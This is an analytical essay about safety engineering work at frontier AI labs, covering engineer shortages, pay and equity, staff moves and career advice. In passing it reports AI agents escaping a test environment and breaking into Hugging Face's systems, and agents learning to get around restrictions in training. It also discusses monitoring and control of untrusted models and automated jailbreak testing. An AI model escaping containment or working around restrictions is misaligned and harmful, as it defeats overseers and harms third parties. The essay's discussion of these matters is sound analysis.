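Engineering time strongly influences which safety measures reach users. In an invented example, a safety team has 12 engineer-months available before the next release. It could spend ten retraining the model, which would prevent 50 serious incidents a year. Or it could build three filters, each of which would take four engineer-months and prevent 15 incidents a year. The team can't do both, and retraining looks slightly better, at 50 incidents against 45.

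But retraining might violate another constraint, and then the company would leave it out of the release. If the chance of that is 30%, retraining prevents only 35 incidents on average, and the filters are the better choice. The team ships the filters, although it knows how to do the retraining and thinks retraining would work better. With 22 engineer-months, the team could attempt both.

A fourth filter idea, as good as the other three, wouldn't help this team, which has no time to build it. That is roughly what Shah means when he says that his team has plenty of ideas. An idea that took much less work to build would help, though. If someone found a way to prevent 40 incidents with two engineer-months of work, the team could build it and still have time for two of the filters, preventing 70 incidents in all. Research can therefore relieve a shortage of engineers when it finds measures that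 are easier to implement.

### What labs are short of

Shah was describing one team at one company, and he was also telling listeners what kind of people he wanted to hire. Other labs might be held back by a lack of engineers, ideas, computing power or attention from management. There is some public evidence for each of these, but it is much stronger for some than for others.

Several sources point to a shortage of engineers. Anthropic's interpretability team said in 2024 that engineering would limit its progress, and its later job posting described engineering and infrastructure as a bottleneck. Employers told MATS that candidates often can't find their way around a large production codebase or judge whether code has to last a week or several years. MATS recommended giving fellows access to large shared codebases to practise on. All this comes from people who were hiring or training applicants,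 but they work at different organisations and their descriptions are specific.

The labs' hiring doesn't entirely fit the claim. If engineers were the only thing missing, labs with billions of dollars would presumably hire as many as they could. Yet Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI when Wiblin interviewed Shah, and by January 2026 Anthropic was only collecting expressions of interest for its Alignment Finetuning team, because the team had filled the headcount set for 2025. A lab may lack engineers who can do this work today and also be unwilling to pay for more, or unable to train them quickly enough.

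When a lab moves an experienced engineer from product work to safety, the product team loses that person. The shortage of engineers in safety work is therefore partly a matter of priorities, since the lab chooses where its engineers work.

The argument for a shortage of ideas depends on which dangers a person has in mind. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that if safety mainly needs "operational excellence" and people who care about the future, Anthropic can probably manage it. He thought things looked grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what Anthropic's present approaches can solve. He also argued that the technical problems of AI safety are not solved. Better implementation wouldn't help much with a problem that nobody has a working method for.

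Shah is more optimistic. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals, but sees no compelling argument that this will happen by default. He also expects that researchers can find most problems in current models and fix them as they appear. People who share those views will see a long list of useful measures for engineers to implement, while people who expect today's methods to fail on much more capable models will think the list is missing its most important items. Both groups could still agree about what Google DeepMind's engineers should do next month.

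Shah's examples also show that new ideas still matter. He named Redwood Research's work on AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to, as probably the most useful outside research for his company, Google DeepMind. The company had always planned to monitor its models. Redwood contributed a way to measure how well monitoring works, including a distinction between models the developer can trust and models it can't.

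Shah also said that two or three years earlier, many people wanted to add more safety research to the pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with it. Now the prevailing view is closer to the opposite, because a model might learn from those texts how to play a malicious AI, or learn in detail how developers plan to catch it. Shah used the example to argue against binding commitments, but it also applies to implementation, since a team that was very good at carrying out what seemed obvious might have spent 2023 putting the wrong data into its models.

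Anthropic's work on testing its filters falls between the two explanations. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of having an internal system that could find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company said it had a technical path that should succeed if it could "execute on it well", but it also called this a research problem and had only moderate confidence.

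It completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the results with bug bounties that ran between April and September. In this case, the original idea seems to have been good enough to succeed with careful execution. But a company is likely to set itself goals that it has some idea how to reach, and problems that nobody knows how to approach don't get a target date, so completed goals are a biased sample.

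Whether safety teams have enough computing power is harder to assess. Safety experiments need GPUs, and training two copies of a frontier model to explain a third is expensive. Filters and monitors also consume computing power every time someone uses the product. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how the company allocates its computing power. Such a measure can show outsiders whether safety's share is growing, but not whether a safety team with a good experiment ready had to wait for machines, which would be the clearest sign of a shortage.

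Management attention affects all the others, because managers set headcount, divide up computing power and decide whether a safety measure is worth a slightly worse product. Shah advised outsiders to treat the companies as apathetic, even though he believes they do care. Everyone is busy, and each change could upset something. Someone who wants a lab to adopt a measure should therefore explain exactly what to do and why it won't hurt the lab's other goals. The same advice would probably help an engineer inside the lab who needs approval from a busy product team.

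A failure at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell why a safety measure wasn't in place. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. The company already had the idea of reading what its agents wrote, but it may have lacked the engineers to finish the monitor, the computing power to run it on every test, or a manager who thought this test needed it. OpenAI's estimate of its own system's performance is also hard to check.

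Managers can respond to competition for recruits as well as to accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice at the company. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account and names no companies or practices. If it is true, engineers can influence which safety measures a lab adopts even if they don't work there.

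A lab may also bring in people from outside because its chief executive is personally interested in their work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability startup. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Buying Goodfire would give OpenAI a team of researchers and engineers at once, but they would still have to learn OpenAI's systems before they could put anything into production.

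Management can also give the existing engineers more time. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the invented example of the retraining and the three filters, the team needed ten more engineer-months to attempt everything. A two-month delay would give a team of five that much time.

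## Pay, moves between labs and the influence of technical staff

A reputation for responsible practices can help a lab recruit engineers, and so can high pay. Engineers are paid mainly in cash salary and equity, which means shares in the company or the right to buy them. A few famous researchers get personal offers worth many times an ordinary package, and news about those offers can badly mislead readers about what most research engineers earn.

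Pay also matters for safety. Engineers who could easily get a job elsewhere may be able to push their employer to be more careful, but those who own a lot of its stock could lose money if it slows down.

### Salaries

In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000, plus equity, for research engineers on its Alignment Science team. A newer version of the advert, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), lists $350,000 to $500,000. This version comes from a copy posted on 30 June by the job board Fast AI Jobs. The board's own summary shows $350,000 as both the minimum and the maximum, so the new range is plausible but unconfirmed.

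If the range is right, the minimum rose by 11% and the maximum by 47% in about half a year. In the newer advert, the experience required depends on the internal job level, so a single advert may now cover both fairly junior and very senior people. The higher figures therefore don't necessarily mean that Anthropic gave its alignment engineers a large raise.

The closest capabilities job is on Anthropic's Discovery team, where salaries started at $340,000 when that was still the top of the alignment range. These ranges don't show that safety engineers earn less, because Discovery was looking for more experienced engineers, and Anthropic doesn't publish salaries for people at the same level. The newer alignment range starts above Discovery's old minimum.

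Both jobs pay well even for this market. Fast AI Jobs calculates a median salary of $300,000 from 89 research engineer adverts that disclosed pay, with a range from about $126,000 to $500,000.

Figures for total pay are harder to trust. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that a junior software engineer at Anthropic gets $250,000 in salary and $125,000 in stock options a year, and that a senior one gets about $562,000 in total. The article gives no source for these figures. It also values the company at $300 billion, less than a quarter of what it was worth when its shares went on sale three months later.

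Anthropic apparently makes engineers one offer and doesn't negotiate pay, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*.

### Equity

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value when the company granted the option. Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion awards of other kinds, according to the company's registration filing, cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

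Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, an engineer with 10,000 options to buy shares at $2.91 would have made about $800,000 before tax, while one with the same number of options at $80 would have made $30,000. Two engineers doing the same job can therefore make very different amounts from their options, depending on when they joined.

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put employees' combined equity at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Most employees have far less. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 people had more than $10 million and about 600 had more than $100 million. Since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, the median employee had around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. These figures are modelled estimates, not payroll data, and they include salespeople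 and lawyers as well as engineers. If the filing's totals include awards to people who have left, the $44 million average is too high for current staff.

Employees usually earn their equity gradually, which is called vesting. An engineer who receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and leaves after one, keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million. If the share price has tripled by then, the shares given up are worth $9 million. Vesting therefore gives employees the strongest financial reason to stay at the companies whose shares are rising fastest.

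Labs can also use vesting schedules to attract people. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered researchers large pay packages that vested unusually fast, so that some could turn their shares into cash within months. However, recruits have less reason to stay once their shares have vested.

Employees may be unable to sell their shares even after they vest. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. They would have to keep the remaining 55% for longer. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17.

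Anthropic also offers "optional equity donation matching", which adds to what employees give to charity from their equity. Its job postings don't list the terms. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Matching could appeal to engineers who took the job partly to fund causes they care about, but donors still benefit from a higher share price because their charities get more.

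### Offers to a few stars

The most famous pay offers came from Meta in 2025, while it was recruiting for a new AI lab. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers of more than $100 million for the first year and up to $300 million over four years. Fortune (2025) described a reported offer of $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch, then at the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Meta disputes the $1.5 billion figure.

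An offer of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year, or 150 times the top of the newer salary range for alignment engineers. Gulf Times, citing Reuters, reported smaller offers, including $20 million a year from Google DeepMind to top researchers. It also reported that OpenAI had offered a few people considering leaving $2 million in cash and at least $20 million in extra equity, and that some had to stay only a year to collect the full bonus.

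These offers go to very few people. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, wrote that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. That number is a guess, but a few hundred would be only 1% or 2% of the 20,900 people the data firm Zeki tracks in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies.

Some of the people Meta approached turned it down, and several chief executives said they wouldn't match its offers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't targeted, according to OODA Loop. So even a very large offer to one engineer may not raise their colleagues' pay.

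### Who moves where

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. It uses the same data to help those startups hire, so it has an interest in showing that the data is useful. The report doesn't name Anthropic among the firm's notable investments.

SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles to work out how many new employees were still at each company after two years. The profiles can be wrong, and the figures cover all employees, not only engineers. Anthropic's figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

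Zeki's figures are newer, and they fit the subject better because they cover research engineers, research scientists and similar staff but not managers or salespeople. Nolan (2026) reported them in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki also relies on public information, so it may miss people.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
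|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | Not given |

The DeepMind hiring ratio is for the third quarter of 2026, and the other three are for 2025.

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in the first column is only two percentage points, which would be four people if SignalFire found 200 whom Anthropic hired in that period. The gap with OpenAI is more convincing. But the people who joined Anthropic in its first two years chose a small, unproven company with a strong mission, and may not resemble the thousands it has hired since.

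Anthropic's hiring ratios look much better partly because it is growing so fast. If two labs of the same size each lose 50 people, but one hires 1,000 and the other hires 100, their ratios are 20 and 2, even though the same share of people left.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. If Anthropic started a year with 100 people, grew by 152% and hired 22 for each one who left, it would lose about seven and hire about 159. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures. The calculation combines growth over several years with a ratio for one year, so the exact numbers may be off, but it suggests that Anthropic does lose a smaller share of its technical staff than OpenAI.

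DeepMind can't be compared in this way because its ratio has fallen so much, from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. It is still hiring more people than it loses. Zeki found a "net loss" of specialists in language models and related systems, since they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 leavers, so their number rose although their share of staff fell.

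Both firms found that people tend to move towards Anthropic. SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It didn't say whether it had adjusted for company size. If OpenAI had 800 engineers and Anthropic had 200, and 5% of each group switched to the other, 40 people would go to Anthropic and 10 to OpenAI, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger staff explained some of the imbalance. According to Zeki, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

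SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that 88% of the people Anthropic offered technical jobs accepted them. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) names Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies best at keeping engineers. Anthropic's retention is therefore high for an AI lab, but perhaps not for a large technology company.

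### Why people move

DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including aggressive offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before an IPO. The stock is presumably less of a draw at Anthropic now, because new employees can no longer join before the shares go on sale. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research and put more of its effort into Gemini. One former engineer said people who thought they had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

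Safety can also be a reason to change labs. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 to do what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job". Leike is a well-known researcher, though, and nobody seems to have published data on how many ordinary engineers move for this reason.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) reported that Amodei worried new recruits were coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The report relied on one unnamed source and included no numbers. The Next Web collected the reactions, which were mostly jokes about people working for money. The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab, which makes the complaint strange.

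High pay could reduce the share of staff who came for the mission without driving any of them away. Suppose a lab hires 100 people who would have come anyway for the mission, and high pay then attracts 300 more who wouldn't otherwise have joined. The share who came for the mission falls from 100% to 25%, though all 100 are still there. Whether this harms safety depends on what the other 300 work on and who makes decisions.

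Anthropic tries to screen for motive in a culture interview that every candidate takes. One applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, although posts on the workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025.

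An interview like this is easy to prepare for. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. *Anthropic CEO急了* repeats a story from social media about an applicant who deleted old posts supporting open-source AI, rehearsed the opposite view and got a job at $1 million a year. The story may not be true, but a determined applicant could easily prepare this way.

Some researchers have another reason to put money first. They told Axios that AI may soon automate much of their work, and they want to earn what they can while they are still hard to replace. If they do become easier to replace, their influence within the labs should shrink too.

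### How staff can influence safety policy

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, sets out the case that technical staff can change what labs do about safety. The companies need specialised people to keep improving their models, and the best are very scarce and can leave for a rival that will pay them just as well. Executives therefore have to care what these people think, including about regulation and risk. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

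The argument holds only if those researchers want more caution and have somewhere better to go. A researcher who thinks every frontier lab is reckless can't credibly threaten to join another one. Contracts can also make it harder to change labs. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that labs were using strict noncompetes, which stop people from joining a rival for a set time, to keep elite staff.

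Employees have become more outspoken. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly criticised its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

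It is harder to show that any of this changed a decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million of his own money to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticised the group. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

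An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that there was a lot of debate inside the company but that its policy depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were responding to a public backlash and to safety incidents. Once some regulation looked inevitable, it made more sense to shape the rules than to oppose them. All these pressures grew at about the same time, so the order of events doesn't show how much each one mattered. A better test would be whether labs whose employees stayed quiet also changed their positions.

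On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying that they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took this as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. Even if the company's stated reason is true, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about raising concerns, especially outside the company.

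Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's October filing had suggested that it would not slow down on its own, so the pause was a real change within about a month. Employees may have contributed to it, but the company had other reasons to act, and the timing alone doesn't show how much employees' views counted.

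People who turn down a lab may also influence it by telling it why, as Amodei asks Anthropic's recruits to do. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying in 2024 that after five such explanations, "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing, though no rival has confirmed this.

### Does this influence reach most research engineers?

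Most of Curi's evidence is about elite researchers, and ordinary research engineers have less bargaining power. By Zeki's count, Anthropic hired 22 technical people for each one who left in 2025, so it could usually replace an engineer quite quickly. Recent graduates have even less bargaining power. SignalFire found that they made up only 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, which hired less than half as many of them as in 2019.

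Some engineers are harder to replace than their pay or fame would suggest. A new hire would need months to learn how a lab's training system fails, or how to get a safety change into a production model. An engineer who already knows either probably has real influence over their own project, but far less than they would need to change the company's position on a California bill.

Ordinary engineers have more power when they act together. On the rough calculation above, Anthropic loses about seven people a year for every 100 it had at the start. If it has about 640 researchers, that is about 45 departures in a normal year, so it would lose more than a year's worth if 50 resigned on the same day. Replacing them would be harder than usual, because candidates would want to know why the others had left.

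Signing a petition is much easier than resigning, so 1,000 signatures don't mean 1,000 people would leave. Even if every signer had a technical job, they would be only about 5% of the people Zeki tracks, though some of those people work at companies whose staff may never have seen the petition. The petition shows that concern about the pace of development extends beyond a few famous names, but not how many signers are research engineers or what they would give up for their views.

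### How equity could pull the other way

Owning stock gives employees a reason to oppose safety measures that might lower its price. For an Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares, a 10% fall would cost $1 million, or two to three years of an alignment engineer's salary. Even without being greedy, an employee who is unsure whether a delay is necessary may find the arguments against it a little more convincing than they otherwise would.

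Wealth can also make people more independent of their employer. An early employee whose shares have vested could sell some of them, resign and never need another job. A recent recruit whose shares are mostly unvested would lose nearly all of them by leaving. So equity may make senior people, who already have the most influence, more independent and newer engineers less so. Employees can sell more of their stock after the 2026 earnings, which should make it easier to see whether money was keeping unhappy people at Anthropic, though some will leave simply because they can afford to.

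Employees also have some formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and can choose most of its directors. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Other employees receive Class E stock, which pays them nothing and lets them vote only on certain matters.

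According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Even an engineer with no public profile therefore has a small say in a decision that could determine who runs the company. Employees could use their votes to resist a trust that had become careless about safety, but also to stop one that wanted to slow the company down, and many would have millions of dollars at stake.

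A safety delay doesn't always hurt the share price. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay on pacing development, Anthropic's shares closed at around $105, 26% above the IPO price. One day's price is weak evidence because many other things affect it, and investors may react differently to a longer or more expensive delay.

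## Whether these jobs advance safety or capabilities

Few research engineers will change a lab's policy, so most of their effect on safety comes from the work itself. That effect depends on what the work is for, who else can use the result, and what would have happened without it.

### Four hard cases

An engineer who makes training 20% faster is doing capabilities work, because the lab wants better models sooner. Safety researchers train models too, so they also get more experiments out of the same chips. But a lab that uses 5% of its computing power for safety will probably still use 5% after the speed-up, and its next model will arrive earlier. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says scaling up models is the work likely to speed up transformative AI the most. Without this engineer, the lab would probably find a similar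 speed-up a little later, since it has strong reasons to keep looking.

Practice environments for agents are harder to judge. They are usually meant to make agents better at long tasks, and they seem to work. In a December 2025 interview published by 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah said that models had become substantially better at working autonomously, partly because companies had started to train for it. The career guide, last substantially updated in August 2024, treats work done after pretraining as less likely to speed up progress, which now looks too generous for the job of building these environments.

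Whether work on a training environment advances safety or capabilities depends a lot on what the environment rewards. If the agent gets full marks for finishing a software task by any means, it may learn to work around whatever is in its way. An engineer could keep the same code but change the grader to deduct marks whenever the agent gets around a restriction. That would be safety-relevant work even if the engineer belonged to a capabilities team.

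Engineers write dangerous-capability tests to find out when a model needs stronger safeguards, for instance because it can break into computers. But a good test of hacking skill is also useful to anyone who wants to train a model to hack better. Shah said that if people apply machine learning to a benchmark, they can generally do well on it, although they tend to pick benchmarks that are within reach. So it matters who at the lab can train against the test. It also matters whether a bad score can delay a launch, because a test that changes no decision doesn't reduce risk. If the lab had no test, an outside evaluator might run a similar one, probably with less access to the model.

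The monitoring engineer's work can advance both safety and capabilities, although the job sounds like the most safety-focused of the four. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access. It then built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a whole run before restoring limited access.

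The engineers who built the monitor made the model safer to use and helped OpenAI restore access to it. Whether they reduced risk overall depends on what OpenAI would have done without their work. If it would have restored access anyway, the monitoring was almost entirely beneficial. If it would have kept the model switched off, the engineers helped bring back a model that could do some harm.

You can't tell from the name of an engineer's team whether their work advances safety or capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of work that does both. 80,000 Hours notes that it is widely considered an alignment technique and has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful.

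The value of a task can also change while the team stays the same. Until recently, Shah said, Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks, because its models weren't capable enough for misuse to be a major concern. Now the company wants research on defending against jailbreaks. A defence that an engineer built in 2023 might have gone unused, but the same work could have helped to prevent serious harm two years later.

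### The case for joining

The argument that a safety-minded engineer should join a lab depends on three assumptions: company teams strongly influence which technical safeguards exist, those teams are short of engineers, and one more good engineer would add something that the person hired instead would not.

Shah made the strongest claim for company teams, telling Wiblin that they probably have more influence than anyone else over the technical side of making AI safe. This is plausible, because only a lab's own staff can change its models or connect a monitor to them. But Shah leads one of these teams, so he might be inclined to think they matter.

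In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that safety staff have few options at a lab that doesn't want their help. He imagined a careless company where ten employees worry about misaligned AI and have about 3% of the computing power. He thought they could still substantially reduce the risk, provided that their measures needed few resources and didn't get in anyone's way.

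Shah replied in the comments that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder, though he thought monitoring the company's internal use of its models after the fact might be an exception. He guessed that the ten would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power, but thought they could still do useful work with that. He thought ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. Shah's two statements suggest that company teams matter a great deal where managers already want safety work done, and much less elsewhere.

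The evidence for a shortage of engineers is fairly specific, but some safety teams have filled every position they were allowed. If a team can hire ten people and has ten good applicants, an eleventh can only displace one of them. A new hire adds a full engineer to the lab only when the job would otherwise have stayed empty.

The effect of taking a job also depends on how much better the person hired is than the next candidate. 80,000 Hours argues that taking a harmful job can do harm even if somebody else would have taken it. A job offer is some reason to think that this person will do the work better than the runner-up, and the labs' high pay and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. For the same reasons, taking a useful job does more good than it would if the runner-up were just as capable.

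Its weak point is that employers may not rank candidates well. Among the people MATS admitted, coding scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, so a lab's first choice may often be no better than its second. The gap between the two is probably widest for rare skills, such as getting a safety change into a production model without breaking anything.

The choice of lab matters too. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving companies that have very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic because many people there would already try to put reasonable measures in place, so one more adds much less, though it might still be a good place to do research that other labs can use. Engineers therefore face a trade-off, because the labs with the fewest safety engineers are often those that would support a new one least.

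Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, reached the opposite conclusion about that trade-off in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about that of some competitors, and he accepted that he was adding to an already worrying concentration of safety-minded people at one company.

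### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thinks that technical safety research and engineering, information security and some policy jobs can be among the best available, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, including engineering jobs that make models more powerful, for people who don't trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed. As a rule of thumb, it also advises against work that has speeding up progress towards transformative AI as a primary effect, though it allows exceptions.

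One argument for an exception is that if computing power keeps growing while AI research slows down, later progress could come more suddenly and leave less time to study each generation of models. Another is that a more responsible lab might do good by staying ahead of careless ones. Anyone who already wants the job has a motive to accept both arguments, and the second applies only if the engineer has chosen a lab that is in fact more responsible.

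The 80,000 Hours guide is probably the most careful public advice on the question, and it draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours considers knowledgeable. But most of it, including its comparison of the companies, is more than two years old. Shah gave feedback on the guide, so his support for company safety teams is not fully independent of the guide's. 80,000 Hours discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

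The guide lists alternatives with fewer of the drawbacks, such as the UK AI Security Institute, university groups and non-profits like METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. These usually can't match a lab's access to models and computing power. That may be acceptable to an engineer who wants to write dangerous-capability tests, but one who wants to put monitors into production has to work at the lab that runs the system.

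### Comparing an engineer with the replacement

The comparison comes down to a simple sum, in which both parts are measured against the person the lab would otherwise have hired:

Net effect = extra safety gained − extra risk from faster capabilities

The scores below are made up, and they use a common scale that nobody has. In each pair, the first number is the engineer's score and the second is the replacement's.

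| Job | Safety gained | Risk added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with a strong runner-up | 10 and 9 | 3 and 3 | +1 |
| Monitoring, if the job would stay empty | 10 and 0 | 3 and 0 | +7 |
| Faster training, with a strong runner-up | 1 and 1 | 9 and 8 | −1 |
| Faster training, if the job would stay empty | 1 and 0 | 9 and 0 | −8 |
| Faster training, by someone who also improves safety | 4 and 1 | 9 and 8 | +2 |

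When the second-choice candidate for a job is also strong, the person hired makes less difference, but a harmful job doesn't become a useful one. People who say that somebody else would have done the work anyway are therefore partly right, though their argument applies equally to safety jobs.

The last row is the hopeful case for taking a capabilities job. The engineer speeds up training a little more than the runner-up would have, but also notices a dangerous fault or persuades colleagues to be careful. The result depends on the 4, a guess about influence the engineer doesn't have yet. If it turns out to be 1, the net effect is −1 again. 80,000 Hours says that hoping to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join it.

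The sum also leaves out what the engineer would have done elsewhere, which was a large part of Carlsmith's uncertainty. Someone who leaves an equally useful job at METR adds nothing to safety overall, unless METR finds a good replacement. If the runner-up for the lab job takes another safety job, the field keeps both engineers, but if their only other offer is from a capabilities team, part of the gain is lost.

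Some people argue that one person's contribution to capabilities is too small to worry about. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1 in 6,000. The adviser thought that what a safety-minded person learned from capabilities work could easily outweigh that.

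The comparison understates the contribution, because most conference authors don't work on frontier models. Anthropic may have about 640 researchers, based on a rough estimate from its job openings. One more would be an increase of 1 in 640, over nine times the figure in the comparison. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the argument, because people can use it to justify unethical work.

### If safety research resembles capabilities research

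Shah described a practical approach to alignment research, in which researchers look at what goes wrong in current models, forecast what will go wrong in the next few, and fix it with fairly normal machine learning. While discussing automation, he told Wiblin that this looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research". If AI systems can greatly speed up capabilities research, he expects they can speed up safety research as well, as long as the lab is willing to devote the computing power to it.

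Because of this similarity, a good capabilities engineer can move to a safety team without years of retraining. This weakens the case for any particular outsider joining, because the lab could instead hire another applicant or transfer one of its own engineers. A safety engineer can also move to capabilities work and bring everything they have learned about training models.

Tools move between teams even more easily than people do. If a safety team writes a faster program for running reinforcement learning, any other team at the lab can use it the same day. A dataset for training a model to refuse requests for weapons is much less useful for improving the model's mathematics. The amount that safety work helps capabilities therefore depends on what the engineer builds, and engineers have some control over that.

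Narrow tools may also be easier for a lab to adopt. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah said that datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are fairly easy for a company to use. A safety technique that has to read a model's internals and also change the software around the model is much harder to adopt, because it involves so many teams. Before using a dataset, he would want to see that it improves one metric without affecting the other obvious ones.

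The usual reply to worries about spillover is that safety work does more good than harm. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk when it also speeds up AI, but says experts disagree strongly about which research has done so. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been too fastidious about the problem. Neither measures how much a piece of safety work sped up AI, and it isn't clear how anyone could measure this.

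Shah's claim also has limits. He said the differences between the two kinds of research are particularly large today and will shrink as AI systems get closer to doing the research themselves. He was describing one approach to alignment, and people who think today's methods will fail on much more capable models would say the resemblance is a sign that researchers are working on the wrong problem. He also didn't expect governance to speed up in the same way, because it takes different skills and the people who do it may be less willing to hand work to AI.

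### When safety staff are moved

Even a carefully chosen safety job can change after an engineer takes it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles, and it advises employees to notice if their work no longer has the effect they wanted. The best-known reorganisations of lab safety teams happened at OpenAI.

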